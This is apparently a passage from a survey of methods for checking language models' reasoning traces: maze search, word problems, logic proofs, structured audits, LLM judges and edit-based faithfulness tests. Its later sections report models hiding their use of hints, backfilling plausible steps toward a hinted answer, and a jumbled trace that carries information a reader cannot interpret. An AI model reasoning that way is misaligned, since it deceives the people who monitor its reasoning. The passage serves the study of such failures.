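Researchers can avoid many of the difficulties of grading prose by choosing the problems and training data themselves. They write a program that generates problems with all the correct steps, train a small model on them, and score its answers and its steps separately. A program does the scoring, so no human or language model has to judge each step. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends mechanical checks like this wherever possible. Researchers can also train a second model on deliberately corrupted steps to find out how much the correct steps matter.

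### Search traces for mazes

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models to find a route through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each model had about 380 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and learned from 500,000 mazes.

The steps came from A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* keeps a list of cells to explore. On each turn it takes the cell with the lowest total of steps from the start plus distance to the goal, where the distance ignores walls. It then adds that cell's open neighbors to the list. Suppose the start is (1, 3) and the goal is (2, 5). The line "create 1 4 c1 c2" adds the cell (1, 4), which is one step from the start (c1) and two from the goal (c2). The line "close 1 4 c1 c2" later marks it as explored. Once A\* closes the goal, it follows its records back to the start to get the route.

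Valmeekam and colleagues wrote a checker that replays a model's trace line by line. It rejects a trace that enters a wall, for instance, or closes a cell that isn't on the list. They compared models trained on routes alone, on correct traces, and on swapped traces. In the swapped data, each maze has its own correct route but the search trace of a different maze. These are the percentages of test mazes for which the models found a legal route:

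| Training mazes | Test mazes | Routes alone | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loops | No loops | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| No loops | No loops, long corridors | 0.0 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| No loops | Open caves | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 |
| Random walls | Random walls | not reported | 56.2 | 89.1 |
| Random walls | Open caves | not reported | 62.1 | 95.4 |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, but they did about as well as those trained on correct traces, and sometimes much better. A second training run on mazes with random walls gave the same ranking. Kambhampati and colleagues base their argument against treating such text as reasoning on this result.

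Even the models trained on correct traces sometimes reached a correct route through an invalid trace. On loop-free mazes, 97.7% of correct routes came with a valid trace, but on mazes with random walls only 81.1% did. Another model, trained on traces of up to 3,500 tokens, produced valid traces for 87.9% of its correct routes on similar mazes. On mazes that needed longer traces, of 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, that share fell to 51.8%, and the model found a correct route only 16.2% of the time.

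On mazes with random walls, reinforcement learning raised the share of correct routes from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of those routes with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. On loop-free mazes, accuracy also rose, but validity stayed at about 98%.

The maze checker also tests coherence directly, because a trace that follows the rules of A\* determines a route. In 8.2% of all responses from the model trained on loop-free mazes, the trace followed the rules but the final route differed from the one the trace determined. About 43% of responses had no errors, so roughly one in six of the traces that followed the rules were paired with a route that didn't match.

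Swapped traces may not help every model. Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a larger model that had already learned from ordinary text, on 50,000 loop-free mazes. It found 99.7% of routes after training on routes alone, 100% with correct traces and 98.0% with swapped ones. On mazes with long corridors, the figures were 78.2%, 99.3% and 76.6%. The model did worse with swapped traces than with no traces on four of the five kinds of maze, and correct traces helped it a lot with long corridors. Valmeekam and colleagues nevertheless describe these results as largely consistent with those of the small models.

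### Manatees in a salt marsh

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, did similar experiments with word problems in English. They used a problem generator that Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) built for *Physics of Language Models*. One of its problems, in slightly more natural English, is:

- Each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the intestine).
- Each salt marsh has three more manatees than each manatee has ilea.
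- Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees.
- Each estuary has two walruses.
- How many organs does a salt marsh have?

The problem doesn't state how many organs a manatee has. The model must work out that this means ilea plus salivary glands, and that the walruses don't matter. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after dividing by 23 counts. This keeps the numbers small. The correct trace has five steps:

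| Quantity | Name | Calculation | Value modulo 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilea per manatee | w | stated | 18 |
| Manatees per marsh | A | 3 + w = 21 | 21 |
| Salivary glands per manatee | Q | A = 21 | 21 |
| Organs per manatee | m | Q + w = 39 | 16 |
| Organs per marsh | z | A × m = 336 | 14 |

A valid trace must pass four checks:

1. It has the expected format and uses only names it has already defined. A trace that used m in the second step would fail.
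2. Each step uses exactly the quantities that the problem requires.
3. The arithmetic is right. Writing 21 × 16 = 15 would fail.
4. The trace ends with the quantity in the question. Stopping at m would fail.

The second check can reject a step that gives the right number. Suppose the model writes m = A + w instead of m = Q + w. It still gets 16, because A and Q are both 21, and still answers 14. The trace is invalid because the step adds manatees to ilea when it should add salivary glands.

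That seems harsh here, because the problem states that A and Q are equal, so A + w would give the right total whatever the numbers were. In another of Puduppully and colleagues' examples, the model adds 7 to the number of cells in an owl when it should add 7 to the number of organs. The result is right only because both numbers happen to be 0, so the step is a real mistake. Both responses are still coherent, because the answer follows from the model's own values.

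The checker also misses some errors because it does not check which operation combines the quantities. If the model multiplied Q by w instead of adding them, it would get 378, which is 10 modulo 23, and its final answer would be 3. The trace would still pass. The model sometimes used the right six quantities in a sum of three products but paired them wrongly. This mistake accounted for all 20 valid traces with wrong answers on problems at the training limit. Some traces with right answers may contain the same kind of mistake, so the checker may undercount errors in those traces.

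### How the gap widens on longer problems

Puduppully and colleagues trained a model with 124 million parameters on problems of up to 15 operations, always with correct traces that had no unnecessary steps. (The manatee problem has five operations.) They then tested it on problems of up to 23 operations, with 4,096 problems at each length:

| Operations | Right answers (%) | Right answer and valid trace (%) | Share of right answers with an invalid trace (%) |
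|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8 | 98.3 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 83.3 | 77.0 | 7.5 |
| 21 | 77.8 | 68.1 | 12.5 |
| 22 | 67.8 | 53.2 | 21.4 |
| 23 | 58.0 | 39.7 | 31.6 |

Almost all right answers had valid traces on problems with the most operations seen in training, but almost a third had invalid traces when problems had eight more operations. A tester who measured this on familiar problems would therefore badly overestimate how often right answers have valid traces on harder ones. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) also trained models from scratch and found that their step-by-step reasoning broke down on problems unlike those in training.

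On the hardest problems, 750 correct answers had invalid traces. Of these, 352 broke the expected format, in at least one case only because the model wrote a capital U instead of a lowercase u. Another 14 had other errors in names or their order, and none had an arithmetic error. The remaining 384 (51%) passed the format and arithmetic checks and failed only when the checker compared them with the problem. Someone who read one of these traces without checking it against the problem would probably notice nothing wrong.

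All but seven of the 384 used a wrong quantity in some step. Puduppully and colleagues sorted these by how the answer survived:

| Why the answer was still right | Traces |
|---|---|
| The wrong quantity or the step's result had the right value | 234 |
| A later step multiplied the wrong value by zero | 119 |
| The wrong value affected later steps, but the answer matched anyway | 20 |
| The model never used the wrong value again | 4 |

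Most of these responses would probably pass the coherence check, because continuing the true calculation from the model's values gives the same answer. The 31.6% therefore measures invalid traces and is weak evidence of how often answers fail to follow from them. Counting the 234 traces in which the value was right as acceptable would lower the figure to 21.7%.

Zeros also make lucky answers more common than in ordinary arithmetic, because a product is 0 whenever one of its factors is. About 15% of the problems have the answer 0, so a model that always guessed 0 would score about 15%. But on the hardest problems, 32% of all invalid traces ended in the right answer, about twice that baseline, so guessing 0 is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

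The share of right answers with an invalid trace was stable across training runs, although accuracy varied. A second run answered only 47.3% of the hardest problems correctly, but 32% of its right answers had invalid traces, the same share as in the first run. Training for twice as long reduced the share only to 29%. However, none of these models matched the original results. Ye and colleagues reported both a right answer and a valid trace on 76.8% of the hardest problems, compared with 39.7% here. In a model that good, the share would be smaller, since at most 23.2% of its right answers could have an invalid trace.

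### The same gap in logic proofs

Larger models show a similar gap on a different task. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, fine-tuned a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to decide whether statements in logic are true, such as "p implies (p or q)". The model wrote out a search for a proof and then its verdict. Lean, a program that checks proofs, replayed every step. The test statements needed longer proofs than those in training:

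| Kind of statement | Right verdicts (%) | Share of right verdicts with a correct trace (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All logical connectives | 86 | 83.7 |
| "Implies" only | 59 | 39.0 |
| Finding one item in a chain of "or"s | 95 | 90.5 |
| Fitting pigeons into too few holes | 48 | 62.5 |

A verdict can only be true or false, so the model is more likely to be right by luck here than in the word problems. Among statements that use only "implies", 99% were true in training but only 14% were true in the test. The model called 37 of the 100 test statements true and gave a valid proof for only one. These figures are rough because they come from one training run and 100 statements of each kind.

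Writing out the search didn't always help either. On the pigeon problems, models of this size averaged 83.4% when they gave the verdict immediately and 36.6% when they wrote a trace first, mainly because about half the traces never reached a verdict.

A model can also write a correct trace and then give a wrong answer. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), which trained small models on questions with correct traces and answers, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters did this in up to 94.8% of cases on one set of questions but only 5.5% on another. These traces split a question into parts by fixed rules, so they may not determine the answer as fully as a calculation does. Without knowing how fully each trace determines its answer, it's hard to tell how many of the wrong answers were incoherent.

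### Swapped and shuffled traces

Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on swapped traces. In one test problem, a bass has 11 of a certain bone, a shark has the same number of another bone, and the question is how many bones the shark has. The model wrote three steps about canned peas and canned broth, each with the value 0, and then gave the correct answer, 11, which doesn't follow from those steps.

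This model answered 82% of problems within the training range correctly, without writing a single valid trace. But most of those problems were short. About 72% of them needed seven operations or fewer, and accuracy fell quickly after that. The table shows accuracy at several lengths, along with the results for a model that wrote no trace and for two models trained on partly shuffled traces:

| Operations | Correct traces | 10% shuffled | 30% shuffled | Swapped traces | No trace |
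|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 7 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 82.3 | 94.4 |
| 10 | 100 | 99.5 | 95.4 | 36.6 | 58.2 |
| 15 | 98.8 | 98.5 | 74.9 | 19.9 | 24.7 |
| 20 | 83.3 | 83.9 | 43.5 | 16.5 | 18.0 |
| 23 | 58.0 | 60.1 | 27.8 | 17.4 | 17.7 |

Within the training range, the model that wrote no trace scored 87.6%, slightly better than the 82% scored by the model trained on swapped traces. So the 82% mostly shows that a model can solve short problems without writing down the steps. On long problems, the model trained on correct traces did far better than the swapped model, which did little better than always guessing 0.

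In the mazes, by contrast, swapped traces worked well even on unfamiliar kinds of maze. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that written intermediate results matter more in longer word problems because these need more successive calculations, whereas the unfamiliar mazes changed the layout but kept the grid the same size.

Puduppully and colleagues made the shuffled traces by putting all the tokens in the first sentences of each trace in random order and leaving the rest intact. For the manatee problem, shuffling 30% of the trace scrambles the first two of its five sentences. Because the shuffling always covers whole sentences, the "10%" version scrambled 21% of the tokens on average.

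Accuracy with 10% of each trace shuffled was essentially the same as with correct traces, though no trace was valid. Most of each trace was still readable, but a single unreadable passage makes the whole trace invalid. The shuffled part could also carry information. In one example, the model wrote a jumble of tokens and then began its readable steps with 13 and 22, the correct values of two quantities from the jumble. In another, it took a wrong value of 5 from the jumble and carried the error through to a wrong answer.

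The jumble seems to work somewhat like the private code that Levy and colleagues imagined, in which a model's text holds results that a reader can't interpret. A tester can't resume the calculation from the jumble without knowing which number belongs to which quantity. But heavier shuffling destroyed the benefit, and with 75% shuffled, the model got only 0.6% of 15-operation problems right.

### Computation that the trace doesn't show

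A model may do useful computation even when its trace is invalid. Ye and colleagues trained simple classifiers on their model's internal activity. Before the model wrote its first step, a classifier could tell which quantities the answer required, with 94.7% accuracy even on problems of 23 operations. Ye and colleagues concluded that the model plans ahead, which would also explain why it almost never calculated anything it didn't need.

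Puduppully and colleagues found a simpler possible explanation for the lack of unnecessary steps. In every training problem, the question is about the last quantity in a chain of calculations, so a model that always works toward the end of the chain will seem to choose only the steps it needs. They tested this by changing the question. If the question in the manatee problem were about salivary glands instead, the model would need only the first three steps. With the changed questions, the model sometimes continued along the original chain. At 20 operations, the share of right answers with an unnecessary step rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, or from 1.3% to 9.6% when the problems had more irrelevant sentences.

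Even then, over 90% of right answers had no unnecessary steps, so the model usually adapted to the new question. When Ye and colleagues' model wrote an unnecessary quantity, their classifier had marked that quantity as necessary in more than half of cases. In those cases, the text seems to have reflected the model's internal computation, even though that computation was wrong.

A model doesn't necessarily use everything that can be read from its internal activity. In *ChainSearch*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, with 3 million parameters, on a puzzle that involves combining some of the given numbers to make a target, such as making 425 from 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75. One trace tries 6 × 75 = 450, goes back, and then finds 10 × 50 − 75. By the end of a trace, a classifier that read the model's internal activity could rank a successful attempt above a failed one about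 94% of the time. The researchers then pushed this activity in the direction associated with success. They tried several ways of finding the direction and many points in the model, but none consistently improved its answers.

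## Rewriting reasoning in words into a form a machine can check

The mazes and word problems in the previous section came with programs that could check every step. Most questions don't, so some researchers have a model write its reasoning as separate steps with stated inputs and results, or have a second model rewrite it that way afterward. The reasoning then has some of the features that make code checkable, such as explicit values and visible dependencies, but many steps still require knowledge or judgment that an interpreter can't provide.

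### Named steps that no computer can run

Cohen and Cohen (2024), in *Watch Your Steps*, introduced a method called Program Trace Prompting. The prompt looks like the documentation of a Python program. It gives the name of each function, what the function takes and returns, and a few example traces, but no working code. One task asks whether a sentence about sports is plausible, such as one in which the soccer player Santi Cazorla scores a touchdown. A correct trace has these steps:

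| Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| `sport_for` | Santi Cazorla | soccer |
| `sport_for` | scored a touchdown | NFL football and rugby |
| `consistent_sports` | soccer; NFL football and rugby | False |

No ordinary Python function could name the sport for every phrase, so the model supplies the outputs from its own knowledge. Across 23 varied tasks, a 2024 Claude model averaged 86.4% in this format and 85.5% with an ordinary chain of thought. About 99% of its steps were well formed, so a program could read them.

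The format makes some incoherent reasoning easy to see. In one of Cohen and Cohen's examples, the first step returns "soccer", but the model passes "rugby" to the last step, which returns True. Every output is right for its stated input, yet the answer is wrong. Cohen and Cohen call this a non-local error, a term that also covers choosing the wrong sequence of steps. They read the traces behind wrong answers and found non-local errors in 22% and a step with a wrong output in the other 78%.

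A step's stated inputs aren't necessarily the ones the model uses. Cohen and Cohen removed the first input from `consistent_sports`, so the step had to compare two sports while receiving only one. Accuracy didn't fall (it was 98.4%, compared with 97.4% before), because the model could still read the missing sport elsewhere in its trace. They then ran that step in isolation with only its stated input, put the result back into the trace, and had the model continue. The new output matched the original only 56.8% of the time, but final accuracy was still 97.4%, because the model often added a second `consistent_sports` step and got the right result there.

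Cohen and Cohen had broken that step on purpose. When they isolated 25 normal steps from 12 language tasks, the model's behavior changed significantly on only three. Most steps therefore seem to use their stated inputs, but the format doesn't guarantee this, so a tester has to check.

### Structured audits and typicality audits

Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to write in a similar format without examples in the prompt. They first trained it on traces written by Claude models, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers in the right format. The main test was medical calculation from a patient's notes. Some calculations use a formula, and others use a list of rules that add points to a score.

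A structured audit is a short handwritten program that inspects the trace. If the model lists four rules, for example, the trace should contain four steps that evaluate a rule. Here are three of the audits:

| Task | Audit | Traces that failed (%) | Right answers when the trace failed (%) | Right answers when it passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | One evaluation step for each rule | 14.0 | 21 | 47 |
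| Rules | Rule outputs added up correctly | 20.3 | 26 | 48 |
| Formulas | Arithmetic exactly right | 49.0 | 84 | 83 |

The second audit checks coherence by testing whether the total follows from the points the model assigned. A fifth of the traces failed it, and about a quarter of those still led to the right answer. Failing the third audit made no difference to accuracy, probably because that audit requires exact equality while the scoring accepts answers within a tolerance.

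More than half of the answers were wrong even when the trace passed one of the first two audits. The audit for skipped rules caught only about a fifth of the wrong answers. About 57% of all answers were wrong, but only 14% failed this audit, and 79% of those were wrong, which is 11% of all answers. Leng and colleagues compare their audits to software tests, which can also miss faults. They say that a trace can pass every audit and still be illogical, and that audits usually miss steps the model carries out incorrectly. Another Qwen model, which they prompted to use the format, failed each reported audit on rule-based tasks less than 5% of the time but got only 31.1% of the answers right.

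A typicality audit reduces each trace to its sequence of step names, such as "get data, convert units, evaluate rule", and estimates how common that sequence is, so nobody has to write tests by hand. By one such estimate, the trained model got 95% of formula questions right in the most typical third of its traces and 72% in the least typical third. But when Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the traces for rule-based questions, its answers were right 33% of the time in the most typical third and 47% in the least typical third. That difference could be chance, but Leng and colleagues point out that if a model makes many errors, its typical traces may be wrong too.

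### VeryTrace's four types of step

Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026), in *VeryTrace*, translate a model's reasoning after the model has written it. Each translated step has one of four types:

- A compute step gives an expression and its result. A program evaluates the expression and compares the results.
- An assume step states a premise. A language model judges whether the premise is consistent with the problem.
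- A deduce step draws a conclusion from listed premises by a named rule, such as "if A then B; A; therefore B". A language model judges whether the conclusion follows.
- A conclude step gives the answer. A language model takes all the earlier claims as true and judges whether the answer follows from them.

The check on the conclude step is a coherence check in words, and it is useful because a model can do everything else right and then report the wrong value. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, asked small models to look up a value stated earlier in the prompt. In one test, when a Qwen model gave the wrong value, a simple classifier could still identify the right one from the model's internal activity 74% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance.

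The translation has two stages. A language model first lists the facts, assumptions, constraints and starting values, using only the question. It then reads the reasoning and writes the typed steps. Zhong and colleagues hide the reasoning during the first stage because a translator that sees it might leave out a constraint that the reasoning violates. After the translation, a program checks that no step relies on a later one and tests any constraints written as formulas. If a check fails, the original model receives a description of the error and tries again, for up to five rounds.

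### The refund argument as typed steps

The refund case from earlier, in which the model first recommends refusing and then recommends asking the manager, can serve as an example. The first stage might extract this from the question:

- Fact 1: The customer is asking on day 20.
- Fact 2: The customer has opened the headphones and tried them once.
- Assumption 1: The shop gives full refunds within 30 days, but only for items in new condition.
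- Assumption 2: The manager may make exceptions.
- Starting values: `day = 20`, `opened = True`.
- Goal: Recommend what the shop should do.

The second stage adds assumption 3, that an opened item isn't in new condition, because the model's reasoning relies on it. The steps could then look like this:

| Step | Type | Claim | Relies on | Expression or rule | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | compute | The request is in time | fact 1, assumption 1 | `in_time = day <= 30` | `in_time = True` |
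| 2 | assume | An opened item isn't in new condition | assumption 3 | none | none |
| 3 | deduce | The headphones aren't in new condition | fact 2, step 2 | if A then B; A; therefore B | `new_condition = False` |
| 4 | deduce | The shop should refuse the refund | assumption 1, step 3 | direct | `recommendation = "refuse"` |
| 5 | deduce | An exception could be fair | fact 2, assumption 2 | direct | none |
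| 6 | conclude | The shop should ask the manager about an exception | steps 1, 3 and 5 | none | `recommendation = "ask the manager"` |

A program can evaluate only step 1, and a language model has to judge the other five. A translator could turn step 3 into a compute step with the expression `not opened`, but running it wouldn't test the premise in step 2.

### What running the steps adds

Zhong and colleagues tested VeryTrace on 30 competition mathematics problems (AIME 2025), on planning a robot's route across a grid, and on working out family relationships from stories. These are the results when the same Qwen reasoning model answered the questions, translated the reasoning and judged the steps:

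| Method | Mathematics (%) | Route planning (%) | Family relationships (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 83.3 | 60.3 | 36.0 |
| Model checks itself with its own questions | 86.7 | 70.0 | 70.3 |
| VeryTrace | 90.0 | 89.3 | 70.0 |
| VeryTrace with a language model making the checks a program would run | 83.3 | 86.7 | 67.9 |

The last row comes from a separate comparison, in which the full version of VeryTrace scored within about a point of the figures above.

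The gain in mathematics was only two problems, and it disappeared when a language model replaced the program. The gain in route planning was much larger, but most of it remained without the program. For family relationships, a program ran only 2.8% of the computation checks, compared with 80.7% in mathematics, so nearly all of the gain came from having a model judge the steps and try again. Self-questioning, a simpler method, did just as well on family relationships.

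These scores measure answers after repair, so they don't directly show how good the checker is. In a separate test on school mathematics, VeryTrace accepted 9.7% of flawed solutions and rejected 11.4% of sound ones.

### Repairs and errors in translation

A translator can accidentally repair a bad argument. Zhong and colleagues instruct it to combine the assumptions from the question with any that the reasoning adds. The policy doesn't define "new condition", so a judge could find assumption 3 consistent with it, but could also accept the opposite assumption, that an item tried once still counts as new, which would support a full refund. Hiding the reasoning during the first stage therefore protects the original constraints, but it doesn't keep convenient premises out of the second stage.

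Translation can also introduce an error. If the translator wrote `day < 30` instead of `day <= 30`, the program would wrongly reject a correct claim that a request on day 30 is in time. A request on day 20 wouldn't reveal the mistake, because it satisfies both conditions.

Withdrawn claims also cause problems. In step 6, the new recommendation replaces the old value, as it would in a program. But the claim from step 4 that the shop should refuse stays on the list that the final judge must treat as true, so the judge may find a contradiction. Leaving out step 4 would avoid this, but the translation would no longer show that the model changed its recommendation.

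To look for the effect of translation errors, Zhong and colleagues had a language model rate 400 translations from 1 to 10. The average rating was 7.72 when VeryTrace's verdict on the reasoning was correct and 7.55 when it was wrong. They take this as a sign that better translations make verification more reliable. But the difference is very small, so either translation errors cause few of the wrong verdicts or the ratings don't reflect the errors that cause them.

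The "direct" rule in steps 4 and 5 is another weak point. It is a fallback for deductions that don't fit the named rules, and it requires only that the conclusion follow from the premises. In the refund case, it covers both steps that involve discretion. Zhong and colleagues even use it in their instructions to find which way a robot faces after turning left, which a program could easily compute. They acknowledge that their small set of rules can force reasoning into coarse steps, and plan to add more rules and connect VeryTrace to formal provers. That should help with mathematics, but a prover can't determine whether an exception would be fair.

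### Language models as judges of steps

Much of this approach depends on how well a language model can tell whether a step follows. Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, tested this with 450 mathematics solutions in which human annotators had marked every step correct. A language model rewrote one step in the middle part of each solution so that it no longer followed. Three models from 2025 then judged either that step, given the steps before it, or the whole solution. They also judged the original versions, which shows how often they raise false alarms:

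| Judge | Bad step rejected (%) | Good step rejected (%) | Flawed solution flagged (%) | Bad step correctly located (%) | Flawless solution flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7 | 11.4 | 89.3 | 57.6 | 54.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7 | 29.6 | 88.4 | 55.8 | 49.3 |
| o4-mini | 92.0 | 10.4 | 94.2 | 68.0 | 40.4 |

Detection rates alone are misleading. DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most bad steps but also rejected almost three in ten good ones. Even o4-mini flagged 40.4% of flawless solutions, though if its errors on each step were independent, it would flag about three quarters of those with 13 steps, the median length. If half of all solutions were flawed, about 70% of the ones o4-mini flagged would be flawed.

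The judges had more trouble locating the bad step than noticing that something was wrong. When they named the wrong step, it was more often too early than too late. The test itself may explain some of the late answers, though probably few of the misses overall. The later steps were left unchanged, so the step after the rewritten one often didn't follow from it either, and a judge could reasonably name that step.

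The results may be worse for ordinary prose, because the bad steps that o4-mini caught had a higher density of mathematical symbols than those it missed (0.235 compared with 0.139). The judges also overrated incomplete solutions. When Mittal and Arike removed 70% of the middle steps, the judges still gave the solutions average completeness scores of 2.9 to 3.3 out of 4, whereas GPT-4.1 gave them 2.2 when shown what was missing. Mittal and Arike used only one prompt for each task and note that better prompts might remove some of these failures.

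A model that judges its own reasoning may also be too generous because it tends to approve what it wrote. To reduce this bias, *FACT-E* (Sun, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) has the model write a deliberately damaged continuation from the same point in the argument. The judge then chooses between the original and the damaged version. Both come from the same model and share the same opening, so familiar style should favor neither. However, the comparison shows only that the original is better than a damaged version. If the original claimed that day 40 was within the 30 days and the damaged version claimed that day 50 was, the judge might prefer the original even though both are wrong.

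### Wrong reasoning with a matching answer

A judge's instructions also have to specify which property to judge. In *SAIL-RL* (Shu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a language model helps train another model to answer questions about images by giving separate yes-or-no verdicts on whether the reasoning is logical, whether it fits the facts, and whether the answer follows from it. For the third verdict, the judge is instructed to ignore whether the reasoning is true. An answer of 3 therefore counts as consistent with reasoning that says 1 + 1 = 3, while an answer of 20 is inconsistent with reasoning that says x + y = 15.

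This is the same definition of coherence used for program traces, except that a language model replaces the interpreter. The rule keeps a judge from marking an answer inconsistent just because it is wrong.

The training reward combines the verdicts with the correctness of the answer. Let $L$, $G$ and $C$ be 1 or 0 for logic, factual grounding and consistency, and let $A$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the response has the right format and the model correctly decides that the question needs reasoning, the reward is

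$$0.9 \times \frac{L+G+C}{3} \times A + 0.1$$

A right answer that passes all three checks scores 1. A right answer with flawed logic scores 0.7 if it follows from that logic and 0.4 if it doesn't. A wrong answer scores 0.1, even if it follows from the logic.

The reward averages the three verdicts on the reasoning, so a lucky answer still receives four times as much as a coherent wrong one, although Shu and colleagues describe the reward as a logical AND gate, in which everything has to be right. Unlike StepCodeReasoner's reward for program traces, it does penalize incoherence when the answer is right. The consistency score stayed nearly perfect during training with this reward but fell late in training when only answers counted. A language model supplied those scores too, so they may partly show that the trained model learned to satisfy this kind of judge.

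### Whether the format changes the reasoning

A check on structured reasoning may not apply to a deployed model that writes ordinary prose. Cohen and Cohen's two formats gave almost the same average accuracy but differed widely on some tasks. The structured format raised accuracy on multistep arithmetic from 73.7% to 87.9% and lowered it on naming geometric shapes from 53.3% to 40.0%. Similarly, Leng and colleagues' model got 83.6% of formula questions right, compared with 75.9% for a model they trained the same way to write an ordinary chain of thought.

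Putting reasoning into a structured trace may even remove the fault a tester is looking for. In one of Karim and colleagues' lookup tests, a Qwen model got none of 400 answers right when the value was far back in the prompt, but got 399 right when they repeated the value closer to the question. Structured traces also restate values, so a model could use the values correctly in a trace and still lose track of them in ordinary prose.

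Leng and colleagues partly address this concern by applying their structured audits to Claude 3.5 Sonnet without training it. They found similar problems with skipped rules, but Claude also wrote in their format. VeryTrace needs no special training and could in principle translate any chain of thought. In their experiments, however, Zhong and colleagues prompted the model to write small numbered steps and list the premises, assumptions and changed values for each.

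A tester could ask the deployed model the same questions in both formats and see whether its answers differ by more than random variation would explain. Such a difference would show that the format affects the answers, but matching answers wouldn't prove that the model reached them in the same way.

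## Altering the reasoning text to see whether the answer follows it

A model's steps can pass every check described so far even if they didn't produce its answer. A tester can find out whether they did by changing the text of the steps and having the model continue from the changed version. If the answer changes too, it depended on the text. This test doesn't need an interpreter, so it also works on reasoning written in words.

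Dependence is a different property from coherence. Suppose a model traces the function that adds up even numbers and doubles the total. The tester changes its total from 10 to 11 and asks for the output again. Four models might respond like this:

| Output after its own total of 10 | Output after the edited total of 11 | Was the original response coherent? | Does the output depend on the total? |
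|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22 | yes | yes |
| 20 | 20 | yes | no |
| 22 | 24 | no | yes |
| 24 | 24 | no | no |

The model that answers 20 both times would probably still answer 20 if the tester deleted its total. The model that answers 22 and then 24 uses its total but doubles it incorrectly.

### Planted mistakes and hints

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues altered the reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tests. They cut the reasoning short, reworded it, replaced it with rows of dots, or planted a mistake in one sentence. Rewording hardly affected accuracy and the dots gave no benefit, so the content of the reasoning seemed to matter more than its exact wording or the extra computation that longer text allows. On three sets of science questions, the reasoning changed the model's answer less than 10%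 of the time, compared with over 60% on algebra problems.

In one problem, 30% of a population own a TV, and 24% of those people own at least four. The model correctly worked out that 7.2% of the population own at least four. After a planted mistake changed the 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't an option, and chose 4.67%. Its answer depended on the text but didn't follow from it. (Lanham and colleagues describe this as picking the closest option, but 7.2% is slightly closer to 6%.)

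Other researchers change the question and let the model write its own reasoning. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues arranged multiple-choice options so that the correct one was always in the same position. Barez and colleagues recount that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed this pattern even when it led to a wrong answer, and their reasoning never mentioned it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) put a suggested answer in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

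These rates depend heavily on the model, the hint and where the tester looks. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned hints more often than other models did, with large differences between types of hint. Keyword searches in *Lie to Me* (2026) found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final text.

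A hinted answer can also follow coherently from the written steps. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem with an added hint that the answer is 4. The model needed a cosine of 0.8 to reach 4, so it wrote 0.8 and finished the calculation. Researchers who examined its internal activity found that it had worked backward from the hint. A tester who resumed the calculation from 0.8 would also get 4.

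Checking the cosine would expose that case, but checking the steps doesn't always help. Suppose a model would normally recommend asking the manager about the headphones refund, but the prompt adds that a colleague favors refusing. The model then writes that the customer opened the item, that it therefore isn't in new condition, and that the shop should refuse. Each step is acceptable and the recommendation follows from them, but the model chose it because of the colleague's preference.

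### Following, correcting or ignoring an error

If an edit doesn't change the answer, the model may have ignored the text, or it may have noticed the error and corrected it. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tried to separate these cases. They started with reasoning that had led to a right answer, planted an error in one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. These are the results for Google's Gemma 2 9B:

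| Questions | Accuracy without edits (%) | Wrong answer after the planted error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5 | 3.9 |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 74.8 | 22.3 |
| Hard reasoning problems | 57.9 | 40.9 |

The model depended more on the text when the questions were harder. Jia and Mu also planted different errors in different tasks, changing numbers and operators in the mathematics and adding misleading statements elsewhere. But the task mattered much more than the type of error. Misleading statements in school mathematics led to wrong answers in only 6.5% of continuations, while changed numbers in a harder set of arithmetic problems led to wrong answers in 64.5%.

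It was harder to tell whether the model had ignored an error or corrected it. When a language model classified the continuations that didn't end in a wrong answer, the share it labeled as ignoring the error ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on its instructions.

Jia and Mu argue that people who monitor reasoning learn little from the text on easy tasks, and that on hard tasks the model follows an error before anyone can intervene. The second claim seems overstated. A monitor can read the same false step, and reading it is useful because the model relies on it.

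Results from Somov and colleagues also suggest that models use the text when they need it. Their largest Qwen model rarely followed edits to its code traces, but it did much better when it graded chemistry answers by filling in a marking scheme. Its score matched its own marks 83% of the time, and matched both the original and the edited marks 70% of the time. Such a score is hard to guess without adding up the marks. Most of the failures disappeared when the models could send the edited text to a program that worked out the answer, so some failures probably came from difficulty with the last calculation.

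### RFEval's inserted arguments

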